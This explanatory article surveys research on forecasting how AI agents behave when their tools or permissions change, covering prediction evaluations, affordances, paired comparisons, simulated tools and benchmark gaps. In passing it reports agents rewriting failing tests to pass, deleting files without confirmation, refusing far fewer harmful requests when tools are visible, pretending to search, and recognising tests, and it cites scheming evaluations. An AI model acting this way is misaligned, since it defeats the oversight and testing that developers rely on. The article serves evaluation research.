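# Forecasting how an AI agent will behave when its tools or permissions change

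## Prediction evaluations and the tools an agent is given

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or the software stops it. The actions available to it depend on its tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a payment interface. Developers test agents before release, but the tools keep changing afterwards, so the test results describe an earlier version of the agent. A prediction evaluation tests whether someone can use earlier results to predict how an agent will behave after such a change. The forecaster sees the results of some evaluations, forecasts the results of others without running them, and receives a score once the agent has run.

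Suppose a developer has tested a coding agent with read-only access to a company's code. The agent can open and search files and suggest a repair as text, which a programmer then applies by hand. The developer now plans to give it a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, so that it can run the company's tests on its own repair, install software, and overwrite or delete files. Before anyone switches the shell on, the developer has to predict in writing how many more bugs the agent will fix once it can run the tests, and how its conduct will change. The agent might rewrite a failing test so that it passes, or clear out a directory that was in its way. The read-only runs contain no examples of either, because the agent could not change files.

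### Chan's design

Alan Chan set out the general form of a prediction evaluation in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post listed under April 9, 2024 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Developers ordinarily test a model for abilities, such as giving useful instructions on building weapons, and for tendencies, such as gender bias in rating job applications. Chan points out that users then put the model in situations that no tester tried, and that there are too many of these to test them all. A decision to release the model therefore rests on a belief about how the test results generalise, and Chan proposes to test that belief.

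The forecaster, typically the developer's own evaluation team, receives the results of a set of initial evaluations and predicts the results of a separate set, the test evaluations. Someone then runs the test evaluations, and a judge grades the forecast against the results. The organiser limits what the forecaster knows and can do, so that the forecaster can't simply run the tests and report the answers. For instance, the forecaster may get only a high-level description of the test evaluations, a description of only some of them, or fewer initial results. The organiser can also cap time and computing power, or restrict access to the model. Chan adds that the limits must not be so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

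Chan gives the example of a regulator in a hypothetical licensing regime. A developer submits a model with its evaluations. The regulator builds test evaluations that cover the same category of task with more varied inputs, and puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run them. The regulator describes each test in detail, asks the developer for a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model will succeed, and compares the predictions with what the model does. If the developer predicts poorly, the regulator could demand more evaluations or closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

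Chan treats accuracy near 50% on these questions as a sign of poor understanding. That standard works only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the coding agent repairs 90 bugs in 100, a developer who answers yes every time scores 90% without showing any insight. It is better to compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster ought to beat. Chan suggests a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. When tools change, an obvious baseline is to predict that the agent with the shell will repair exactly the bugs it repaired without it.

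The initial and test evaluations have to differ in some deliberate way, which is called the test shift. Chan mentions more varied inputs, different tasks, and different tools, such as web search. Users add tools to a model after deployment, so a test with different tools imitates a change that will happen anyway. In 2024, Chan covered changes in tools in only one sentence and a footnote of an appendix. The topic deserves more space now that agents have become a common way of using language models.

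Chan also raises the alternative of running more evaluations and skipping the forecasts. This is good advice for one shell and a sealed-off test machine, but it becomes impractical as tools multiply. Ten optional tools make 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets, or 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 if each tool can be absent, read-only or fully enabled, even before varying the tasks. A developer can test a few of these, and accurate forecasts for those few give some reason to trust forecasts for the rest. Chan cites Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) for an early version of the idea, but Hubinger doubted that skill on testable cases carries over to the ones that matter.

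### What changes and what stays

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) writes an agent as *h*(*x*; *M*, *T*), where *x* is the task, *M* the language model, *T* the set of tools, and *h* the code that joins them. This code, called the scaffold here and the harness in many papers, determines how the agent calls the model and the tools, keeps track of intermediate results, recovers from errors and ends the run. The paper holds *M* and *T* fixed and improves *h*. A tool shift keeps *M* and replaces *T* with another set *T*′, and the forecaster has to use results for *h*(*x*; *M*, *T*) to predict results for *h*(*x*; *M*, *T*′).

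Ideally the scaffold *h* also stays the same, but it seldom can entirely, because it supplies the text describing which tools exist and how to call them. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, ran 14 models in one plain scaffold that has only what products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI share, a set of tools and a control loop. It avoided the products because a score obtained in one reflects the product's engineering as well as the model, and that engineering changes between releases. A developer who adds a shell by upgrading to a newer product has changed *h* and *T* together and cannot tell which change made the forecast wrong. A paired comparison, which runs the same tasks with and without the tool while everything else stays fixed, avoids this problem.

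A permission is what an agent may do with a tool. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to read files but not write them, or to run shell commands with or without network access. An agent's powers can therefore change a great deal while its list of tools stays the same, so a forecaster can't determine what the agent is allowed to do from a test description that only names the tools.

### From affordances to behaviour

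Tools and permissions are the main kinds of affordance, a concept central to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The paper defines a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". These include internet access, a code interpreter, a robot arm and the number of people the system interacts with. Guardrails take affordances away from a system.

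The framework traces an AI system's effects on the world back to its behaviour, and then to the causes of that behaviour. Behaviour depends on the affordances available to the system and on its capabilities and propensities, roughly what it could do and what it tends to do. Capabilities and propensities depend on the algorithms inside the model, which training produced from data and computing power. People's decisions about training, deployment, security and governance underlie all of these. When a developer adds a tool, it affects behaviour by changing the system's affordances, while the model's weights stay the same.

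Sharkey and colleagues divide capability according to how much it depends on affordances. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances, and its reachable capabilities also include what it could do by using those to gain more. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could browse to a calculator. For scoring a forecast, the relevant capability is how often the agent succeeds at a task with a given set of tools, which is close to contextual capability.

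A forecast should cover the capabilities an agent can acquire as well as those it starts with. An agent with access to a shell, for example, may be able to install a browser, write itself a new script or call an outside service. A forecast based only on the commands already on the machine would miss these possibilities.

In this framework, affordances and absolute capabilities vary independently, so a new tool doesn't change absolute capabilities. In practice the two can change together, because a tool usually comes with instructions for its use. Models learn from instructions in their prompts, and Sharkey and colleagues hold that the same model with a different prompt has different absolute capabilities. By their account, a developer who gives the coding agent a shell and three pages of advice on using it has changed both its affordances and its absolute capabilities.

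Sharkey and colleagues recommend that proposals to change a system's affordances, including through plugins, interfaces and scaffolding, undergo an audit with a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) has since set out a similar approach. It is part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories to the code commit to updating their risk report if they have reason to think that something has materially undermined their case for calling the risks acceptable. One example is a change in affordances through "access to additional tools". If a company makes such a change deliberately,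 it must complete the update before the change reaches the market. It must therefore, in effect, forecast how a tool will alter its model's risks, although the measure on updates does not provide for scoring that forecast.

### What the agent can do and what it chooses to do

A new tool raises questions about both an agent's capability and its propensity, which is how often it chooses an action that is open to it. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-3.5, which could produce harmful content but usually refused to unless users found ways around the refusals. They also point out that one demonstration in any setting proves that a system can do something, whereas establishing what it tends to do requires testing at least a representative sample from a very large space of settings.

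For the coding agent a little arithmetic shows how much the read-only tests leave open. Let *a* be 1 if an action is open to the agent and 0 if it is not. Let *p* be its propensity to choose the action when it is open, and *c* its competence, meaning how reliably it can use the tool to bring the result about. The rate at which the result occurs is then

*r* = *a* × *p* × *c*.

During read-only testing, *a* = 0 for deleting files, so *r* = 0 regardless of *p* and *c*. A thousand runs without a deletion are consistent with both an agent that would never delete anything and one that would do so at every chance. Once the agent has a shell, *a* = 1, and if it tries to delete files in 5% of runs and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, it deletes files in 4% of runs. The developer has to estimate *p* and *c* from other evidence. One place to look is the repairs the agent wrote out as text, since some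 may have recommended deletions. Even then, the same model's *p* can change depending on what other options the agent has.

Capability, too, depends on both competence and propensity. A shell doesn't help an agent on tasks where the agent never opens it, even if the agent can use a shell perfectly.

A model's written answers about hypothetical choices are even weaker evidence of how it will behave as an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that defines machine behaviour as dependent on a system's affordances, describes models that agree well with moral frameworks on written dilemmas but behave destructively as autonomous agents with conflicting goals. Answering a dilemma differs from working as an agent in many ways besides the tools, so this contrast doesn't measure the effect of tools. It is still some reason not to infer an agent's propensities from a questionnaire.

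The European chapter keeps the same distinctions in its list of risk sources, which puts the ability to use tools under capabilities, a tendency to deploy capabilities harmfully under propensities, and access to tools under affordances. It also covers elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to get the best performance a model can give. Signatories are to match the scaffolding and tool access of the expected use. This matters for forecasting because a developer who spends a month tuning the read-only agent and an afternoon on the version with the shell will probably measure a smaller gain from the shell than users later get.

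### How much of the design researchers have tried

No preprint from mid-2025 to late 2026 appears to report a study in which researchers collect initial results, make a forecast under limits, change the agent's tools, and then score the forecast. Researchers have come close by either forecasting behaviour without changing the tools or changing the tools without making a forecast.

The forecasting work changes something other than the agent's tools. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) changed the model. Two models produced 500 recorded runs, and each of 100 open-weight models computed how probable every recorded step was. The researchers used these probabilities, with the other 99 models as a guide, to predict each model's success rate as an agent on different tasks without running it on them. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) changed the data. A forecaster trained on some kinds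 of question from a dataset also beat two frontier models on a kind left out of its training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is closest to Chan's procedure because the researchers fixed their methods and claims in advance and scored them once on an untouched test set. In one of its tests, on sycophancy, the average of other models' results correlated at 0.37 with the measured behaviour of Llama-3.3-70B. The model's own predictions correlated at 0.20, even though it was shown the exact test questions. A developer who asks the coding agent what it would do with a shell may therefore get a less accurate forecast than other models' results would give.

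In studies that do change an agent's tools, no one predicts the result beforehand. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes requests that none of the available tools can satisfy, so the agent should not call any of them, and then adds the missing tool mid-conversation to see whether the agent calls it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) introduces a shortcut tool that replaces a chain of several calls and checks whether agents use it or keep to the sequence they learned in training. Either experiment would become a prediction evaluation if someone wrote down the expected result first.

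The clearest sign that such forecasts would be hard comes from medicine. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) altered patients' records and scored how well six models' answers responded to the changes. Each model was tested both answering in a single pass and working as an agent that had to fetch sections of the record through a tool. Five models scored 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points higher as agents. The sixth, GPT-5.4, scored 0.050 both times, although it called the tool about as often as the others and retrieved the same information. A forecaster who knew about the five gains would have expected GPT-5.4 to improve too, and counting its tool calls would not have corrected the mistake.

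Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* compares two sets of the organisation's own tests. In May 2024 Apollo designed evaluations for what it took to be necessary components of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. In December 2024 it published evaluations of scheming itself. Apollo describes the comparison as less rigorous than a published paper. Because it was made after the fact, it is evidence about how informative the first tests were, not about how well a person could have forecast from them. Still, any forecaster has to start from initial evaluations, and these were a poor guide to scheming even though specialists had built them to give early warning of it.

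## Kinds of tool change and what must be held fixed

A shell is an unusually broad tool because it lets an agent read, calculate and overwrite. Most changes are narrower than adding or removing a shell, and the evidence a forecaster should look for depends on what has changed.

### Kinds of change

Some tools only give the agent information. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of 177,436 public tools, calls these perception tools and gives internet search as an example. To forecast the effect of a search tool, one can count the failures in the initial evaluations that came from a missing fact. Search won't fix failures where the agent had the facts but reasoned badly. It won't fix all the others either, because the agent still has to decide to search, find the right page and use it.

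Other tools, such as one that sends cryptocurrency, act on the world. Runs from before the agent had such a tool contain no examples of the agent using it, just as the read-only coding agent's runs contain no file deletions. Stein uses download counts to estimate that action tools grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

A developer can also widen the permission on a tool the agent already has, for example by letting it delete calendar events as well as read them. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool as pure (it only calculates), read, write or destructive. A destructive action, unlike a write, can't be corrected later. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have already read it. The forecaster can use the calendar agent's read-only runs to see whether it finds the right event, but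 not whether it would ask before deleting one.

A substitute tool lets the agent do the same things through a different interface. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a text simulation of household chores in which the agent moves with a tool called Go. They renamed it NavigateTo, and in a further version merged it with the tools for opening and closing containers to form a single tool called ReceptacleControl. The forecaster has to judge whether the agent's skill depends on what the tool does or on its name and format.

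When a developer removes a tool, the old transcripts show how often the agent relied on it, but not what the agent would have done without it. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving an existing fix. A forecaster who assumed that all of those successes would become failures would have predicted a fall of about 55 points once Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access. The score fell by 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the agent evidently solved many of those tasks another way.

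Finally, an agent may receive a tool that its task doesn't need. For example, *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) asked models for the currency code of the euro while offering them a currency converter. Adding unneeded tools substantially changed how several models behaved, although the natural forecast is that nothing will change.

### The quantity to forecast

In all these cases the thing to forecast is how much the rate of some outcome changes on the same tasks. Let *Y<sub>i</sub>*(*T*) be the rate of the outcome on task *i* when the agent has the set of tools *T*. Over *n* tasks, the effect of changing *T* to *T*′ is

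Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*Y<sub>i</sub>*(*T*′) − *Y<sub>i</sub>*(*T*)].

The baseline forecast is no change, or Δ = 0. A paired comparison measures Δ by running every task under both sets of tools. With one run per condition, only the tasks whose outcome differs contribute to Δ. If the outcome occurs on *b* tasks only with the new tools and on *c* tasks only with the old ones, then Δ = (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used this design to measure the effect of a wrong tool input. In each of 1,085 pairs, the same model attempted the same task twice, once normally and once with a wrong value in the first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. Only the altered run failed in 286 pairs, and only the normal run failed in 47, so the error rate rose by (286 − 47)/1,085, or 22.0 percentage points. The calculation is the same when the two runs differ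 by a tool. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because a hard task tends to be hard in both conditions. If Gurram's pairs are treated as independent, two unrelated samples of tasks would each have needed to be about 70% larger to give the same precision.

Some task outcomes will change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of labels, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Running the agent twice with the old tools is worthwhile because it shows how many outcomes change when the tools stay the same.

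A forecast must also specify which outcome it predicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on Paturi and colleagues' questions was 76 percentage points lower when it had the unneeded tool, yet it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A forecast of "little effect" would have been roughly right about tool calls but very wrong about task success. With a payment tool, the relevant outcome may be a particular action, such as a transfer above the user's limit, which can't be detected from the success rate or the number of calls.

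A forecast should also specify the scoring method in advance, because the same forecast could be right by one method and wrong by another. Gurram obtained the 22-point figure with a program that checked each run against the correct tool results. On the same pairs, errors rose by 2.5 points when scored by a panel of three language models and fell by 3.2 points when scored by a crude text match.

### What else changes with the tool

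When a developer adds a tool, other things usually change too. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) separated several of these changes by giving six open models the same questions under different conditions. The models reasoned without tools, had working tools that computed all or part of the answer, or had inert tools that looked identical but answered every call with "no information". For some subjects, there was also a condition in which the prompt included the tool's report, so the model didn't need to call anything. The table gives the share of correct answers for three combinations of model and subject.

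| Condition | Qwen3-8B, molecules | Qwen3-8B, financial tables | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Inert tools | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Working tools | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Tool's report in the prompt | 0.99 | not run | not run |

The change from no tools to inert tools estimates the effect of the tool descriptions, the calling format and the limits on the run. The change from inert to working tools estimates the effect of the information the tools return. For molecules, these effects are −0.08 and +0.48, a net gain of 0.40. For financial tables, they are −0.19 and +0.08, so accuracy falls by 0.11 even though the information helps. The split is approximate because a model may call an inert tool more or less often than a working one. A forecaster who considered only what a calculator can compute would have predicted the wrong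 direction for both financial tables and mathematics.

A tool's description can affect an agent's behavior even when the tool stays the same. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) showed that editing only the description could greatly increase how often models chose a tool over its competitors. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, shuffling the order of the descriptions changed accuracy, mostly on tasks where the tools were no help. The wording of the question can also affect whether a model uses a tool. Qwen3-8B called Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's atom-counting tool under four wordings of one question and answered correctly each time. Under a fifth wording, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. Testing an inert tool with the same description controls for the effect of the extra text, and repeating the test with several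 wordings shows how much the result depends on any one of them.

Experiments on an agent's choices need controls that separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being told to use it. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) did this with harmful requests in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in ordinary conversation and 96.3% when a system prompt encouraged tool use but offered no tools. It refused 39.5% when it could see the relevant tools but was told to reply in conversation, and 9.6% when told to make the call. An earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues treated tool availability as a single factor, so it could not separate these effects. Some of the drop that Rodríguez and colleagues found may come from a change in scoring, because a language model judged the replies in the conditions without tools,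 while a program looked for harmful calls in the others.

The answer format can shift a score even when no tool is involved. Phi-4 scored 0.71 on Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's graph questions when they took the most probable first letter as its answer, and 0.80 when they read the letter after the word "ANSWER:". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and changing the scoring to match, moved safety results by about 5 to 20 points. The remedy is to have the agent give its final answer in the same format in both conditions and to score both the same way.

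Changing the scaffold can have as large an effect as adding a tool. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They recommend either locking the scaffold or varying it deliberately. To vary it deliberately when studying a tool change, a forecaster would run two scaffolds, each with and without the tool. If the tool's effect differs between them, the forecaster has to state which scaffold the forecast applies to. The calling format can also have an effect this large. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of Gurram's runs when it had to write calls as plain text, and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format.

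Both conditions should also have the same machine and the same limits on time and tokens. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings alone can move coding scores by several percentage points. Equal limits can still be unfair to the agent with more tools, since tool calls use up tokens, so the tester should record how many runs hit a limit in each condition.

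The model may also have trained with a similar tool. Kim and colleagues trained some agents with one-line tool descriptions and others with richer guidance. The two groups could score about equally well with the original tools, but the agents with minimal guidance did far worse once the researchers regrouped the tools. A forecaster who saw only the initial evaluations would have had no warning of this. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, agents fine-tuned on example runs tended to keep calling a tool by its old name after the researchers renamed it. Renaming or regrouping a tool while preserving its function is therefore a good test of whether a forecast will hold for unfamiliar tools. If the product will ship with the familiar tool, however, the main comparison should use that tool.

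A developer can write a permission limit into the prompt or enforce it in software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an instruction such as "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Kovalenko and Redchych used a prompt to tell models to confirm before any irreversible action, but their base model still made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation in one set of tests. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules that the application enforces, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes. In *r* = *a* × *p* × *c*, a written rule leaves *a* at 1 and can only lower the propensity *p*, whereas a software block sets *a* to 0. A tester can separate the two effects by testing the written rule and the software block independently. The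 log should include blocked attempts, since they are evidence of what the agent would do if someone lifted the block.

### Simulated tools

Developers can't safely test whether an agent makes bad payments by letting it make real ones. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024) instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, which exposed risky actions without causing harm. This method works only if the agent behaves as it would with the real tools, which researchers have since begun to check.

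*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The researchers restored the app's state before each call, so that any difference came from the tool itself. A simulator built only from the documentation returned generic error messages, while one built from observations of the real tools' behavior reproduced the specific error codes, and its replies were roughly three times as similar to the real ones.

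*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses about 120,000 sessions in which employees worked with the coding agent Codex. The team gave a simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four (50% is chance). When the team reran the same model with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

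This is the best evidence so far that simulation can replace real runs, but it is weaker for a tool that nobody has used yet, because there are no past calls to the tool and the original session never included it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their forecasts as evidence of robustness to abrupt changes in the actions available to a model. Their ChatGPT forecasts, which did not use this simulator, also show how large an error a mismatched environment can cause. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate was 35.2. The team traced most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product.

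Gurram made a more direct comparison by running 80 tasks on each of four OpenAI models with both simulated and real tools. The agents called tools in 84.7% of runs either way. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of simulated runs and 11.6% of real ones. These rates met a standard of equivalence set in advance, with a margin of 10 percentage points in either direction. GPT-4.1 on its own did not meet the standard, as its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. Ten points is a generous margin, and a simulator that preserves this outcome might still distort task success or harmful actions.

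A simulated tool can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In pilot runs for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the test system ignored misspelled field names, so a filter that used one silently returned the whole database. Another fault listed the records that complied with the rules first, which hid any tendency of the agent to stray outside its assigned group. The researchers found that fault by looking for ways the system might be protecting the agent, since no failing test had revealed it, and they discarded dozens of runs. They recommend trying to break the tools before collecting any data.

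An accurate simulation may still fail if the agent recognises it. A detector in Williams and colleagues' study classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents running a simulated habitat noticed placeholder names and sensor clocks that started at zero. After the researchers fixed these, no agent claimed in its reports to be in a simulation, though an agent may suspect one without writing it down. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined the models' reasoning instead, and found that most of the models tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

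Simulating the tools in both halves of a paired comparison removes part of this problem, because suspicion that is equally strong in both cancels out of Δ. It doesn't help if the new tool itself reveals the test, as an unlimited payment account might. To find out what agents react to, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) ran tasks from real use of Claude Code in the evaluation's scaffold. If a model recognises a test there, the environment is responsible, since the task came from ordinary work. A tester can check the new tool the same way, by adding its simulated version to ordinary tasks and seeing whether suspicion rises.

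## How added tools raise measured capability

Giving the same model different tools or a different scaffold sometimes barely changes its score and sometimes changes it by nearly 50 percentage points. To beat the no-change baseline, a forecaster has to predict which will happen. The size of the change depends largely on what else can go wrong in the task.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a question requires an agent to identify a company, find its annual report in a folder, read off the revenue and convert it into euros at today's exchange rate. The agent answers correctly only if all four steps succeed, so its success rate is

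*P* = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × *q*<sub>3</sub> × *q*<sub>4</sub>,

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that step *k* succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. Without web access the agent can only guess today's rate. If it manages each of the first three steps 90% of the time and guesses well enough 5% of the time, it answers about 4% of the questions. A search tool that lifts the last step to 0.9 lifts the total to about 66%.

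If the reports are blurred scans, which the agent reads correctly only 5% of the time, the same tool raises its success rate only from about 0.2% to 4%. The tool also adds little if the agent could do almost as well without it, for instance because the folder already contains last week's exchange rates.

| Situation | First three steps | Last step, without and with search | Success without search | Success with search | Gain in points |
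|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reports | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.9 | 3.6% | 65.6% | 62.0 |
| Blurred reports | 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.9 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 3.4 |
| Clear reports, recent rates in the folder | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9 | 58.3% | 65.6% | 7.3 |

Search multiplies the success rate by 0.9/0.05 = 18, whether the reports are clear or blurred. This ratio depends only on the step that the tool improves, while the gain in percentage points depends on every other step too. A forecaster who has seen a tool add 62 points on one set of tasks shouldn't expect it to add 62 points on another, even if the agent uses the tool equally well on both.

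Failed transcripts help estimate the *q*s, but only up to the point where each run broke down. A run that ends with a misread scan contains no evidence about whether the agent could have converted the currency. An early failure can therefore conceal a later weak step, and someone who counts only the first failure in each run will overestimate the gain from fixing it.

Multiplying success rates averaged over all tasks can also give the wrong overall rate. If two steps each succeed on half the tasks, the product is 25%, but the true rate is 50% if both steps succeed on the same tasks. It is safer to multiply the rates within each type of task and then average the results.

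A real tool may also strengthen several steps, or let the agent repeat one. If a coding agent writes a correct repair half the time and can use a shell to recognise a bad one, three independent attempts give it an 87.5% chance of success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for agents taking explicit steps to check their results, such as writing unit tests. Agents that did so were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. These are correlations, and an agent may check its work more often when the task is already going well.

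### Access and competence in web research

In the exchange-rate example, the agent with search finds the rate 90% of the time. Harder questions take more than web access. OpenAI's BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve their questions with or without browsing. An early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches, also failed.

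ChatGPT with browsing therefore scored poorly partly because of how OpenAI chose the questions. The range of scores among agents that can all browse is more informative. Deep Research went from about 10% to 51.5% as it spent more computation on its answers, with the same web available throughout. GPT-4o-mini scored 0% in one research agent and 10% in another. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero without the web, and that DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner and an executor. An agent needs web access to answer more than a few of these questions, and its score then depends on its competence.

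By July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) was listing BrowseComp scores of 90.1% for GPT-5.5, 64.1% for its own agent, and 51.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer who had concluded from ChatGPT in early 2025 that browsing doesn't help with BrowseComp questions would have been badly wrong about the next year's models.

*MedBrowseComp* (2025) more clearly separates the effect of tool access from the model's competence. On 50 medical questions, OpenAI's o3 answered 19 correctly with ordinary search and 25.5 as a deep research agent, which can browse repeatedly instead of making a single query. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 14 to 24.5. The gains were largest on questions that required four or five linked facts, where the deep research agents more than doubled the baseline accuracy.

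This pattern is expected when an answer depends on a chain of facts. If better browsing raises the chance of finding each fact from 0.8 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on one-fact questions, but from 33% to 59% on five-fact questions. A tool that helps only once should instead help less as the chain gets longer. *MedBrowseComp* also found this decline, on a larger set of questions, when models received retrieved documents to read before answering. The comparison of agents used only 50 questions, so the sizes of the gains are rough estimates.

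### Where the large coding gaps come from

Some of the largest reported gaps come from Kapoor and colleagues' public leaderboard, which includes SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The leaderboard reports results for two scaffolds. SWE-Agent provides a custom shell interface for editing code, while the leaderboard's own Generalist scaffold uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of the bugs with SWE-Agent and 34% with the Generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fixed 46% and 12% respectively, and o4-mini fixed 54% and 6%.

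Each configuration ran once, but gaps of 17 to 24 tasks out of 50 are too large to put down to chance. It is less clear that they measure the value of better tools. Agents in SWE-Agent also spent roughly three to four times as much on model calls. And o3 scored 46% in one scaffold and 0% in the other, while GPT-4.1 scored 44% and 2%. A model that repairs nearly half the bugs in one scaffold and almost none in another is probably failing at a single step, such as submitting an edit in the required format. If so, much of the gap comes from a fault in the weaker scaffold, and a forecaster could not expect the same gain from adding SWE-Agent's tools to a scaffold that works.

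Specialised tools don't always outperform general ones, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that the task-specific scaffold beat the general one in 11 of 12 comparisons on these bugs and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard has since added a notice that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better in Claude Code, a general coding product, than in the benchmark's own scaffold. Which scaffold works better can also depend on the model. On a web navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold that automates the browser, while OpenAI's models did better with one that works from screenshots.

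Zhang and colleagues also cite a 9.5-point gap between a standard scaffold and Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, but the evidence for it is weaker. They took both scores from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page run by Morph, which sells a code-search tool for agents. The lower score came from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which lists 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60, for a run in SWE-Agent with a 250-turn limit. The higher score, 55.4%, appears as self-reported in an April chart by Quesma (2026), and Morph's page no longer showed it by November.

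Other testers found a smaller difference. Augment Code, which makes a competing coding agent, reports in *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* that Opus 4.5 scored 49.75% in Claude Code. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran the model in Terminus-2, a scaffold that provides only a command line.

| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source of the score | SWE-bench Pro |
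|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 (command line only) | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | self-reported, listed by Quesma | 55.4% |

CAIS also lists Anthropic's own reported score of 51.6% for the model. Claude Code's advantage over SWE-Agent is therefore probably closer to 4 points than 9.5, and its additional tools can hardly explain that advantage if a bare command line does as well. The testers used different machines and time limits, so gaps of a point or two in the table mean little. CAIS hid each project's version history and blocked GitHub, so fixes copied from those sources didn't inflate its score.

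### New tools for things a shell can already do

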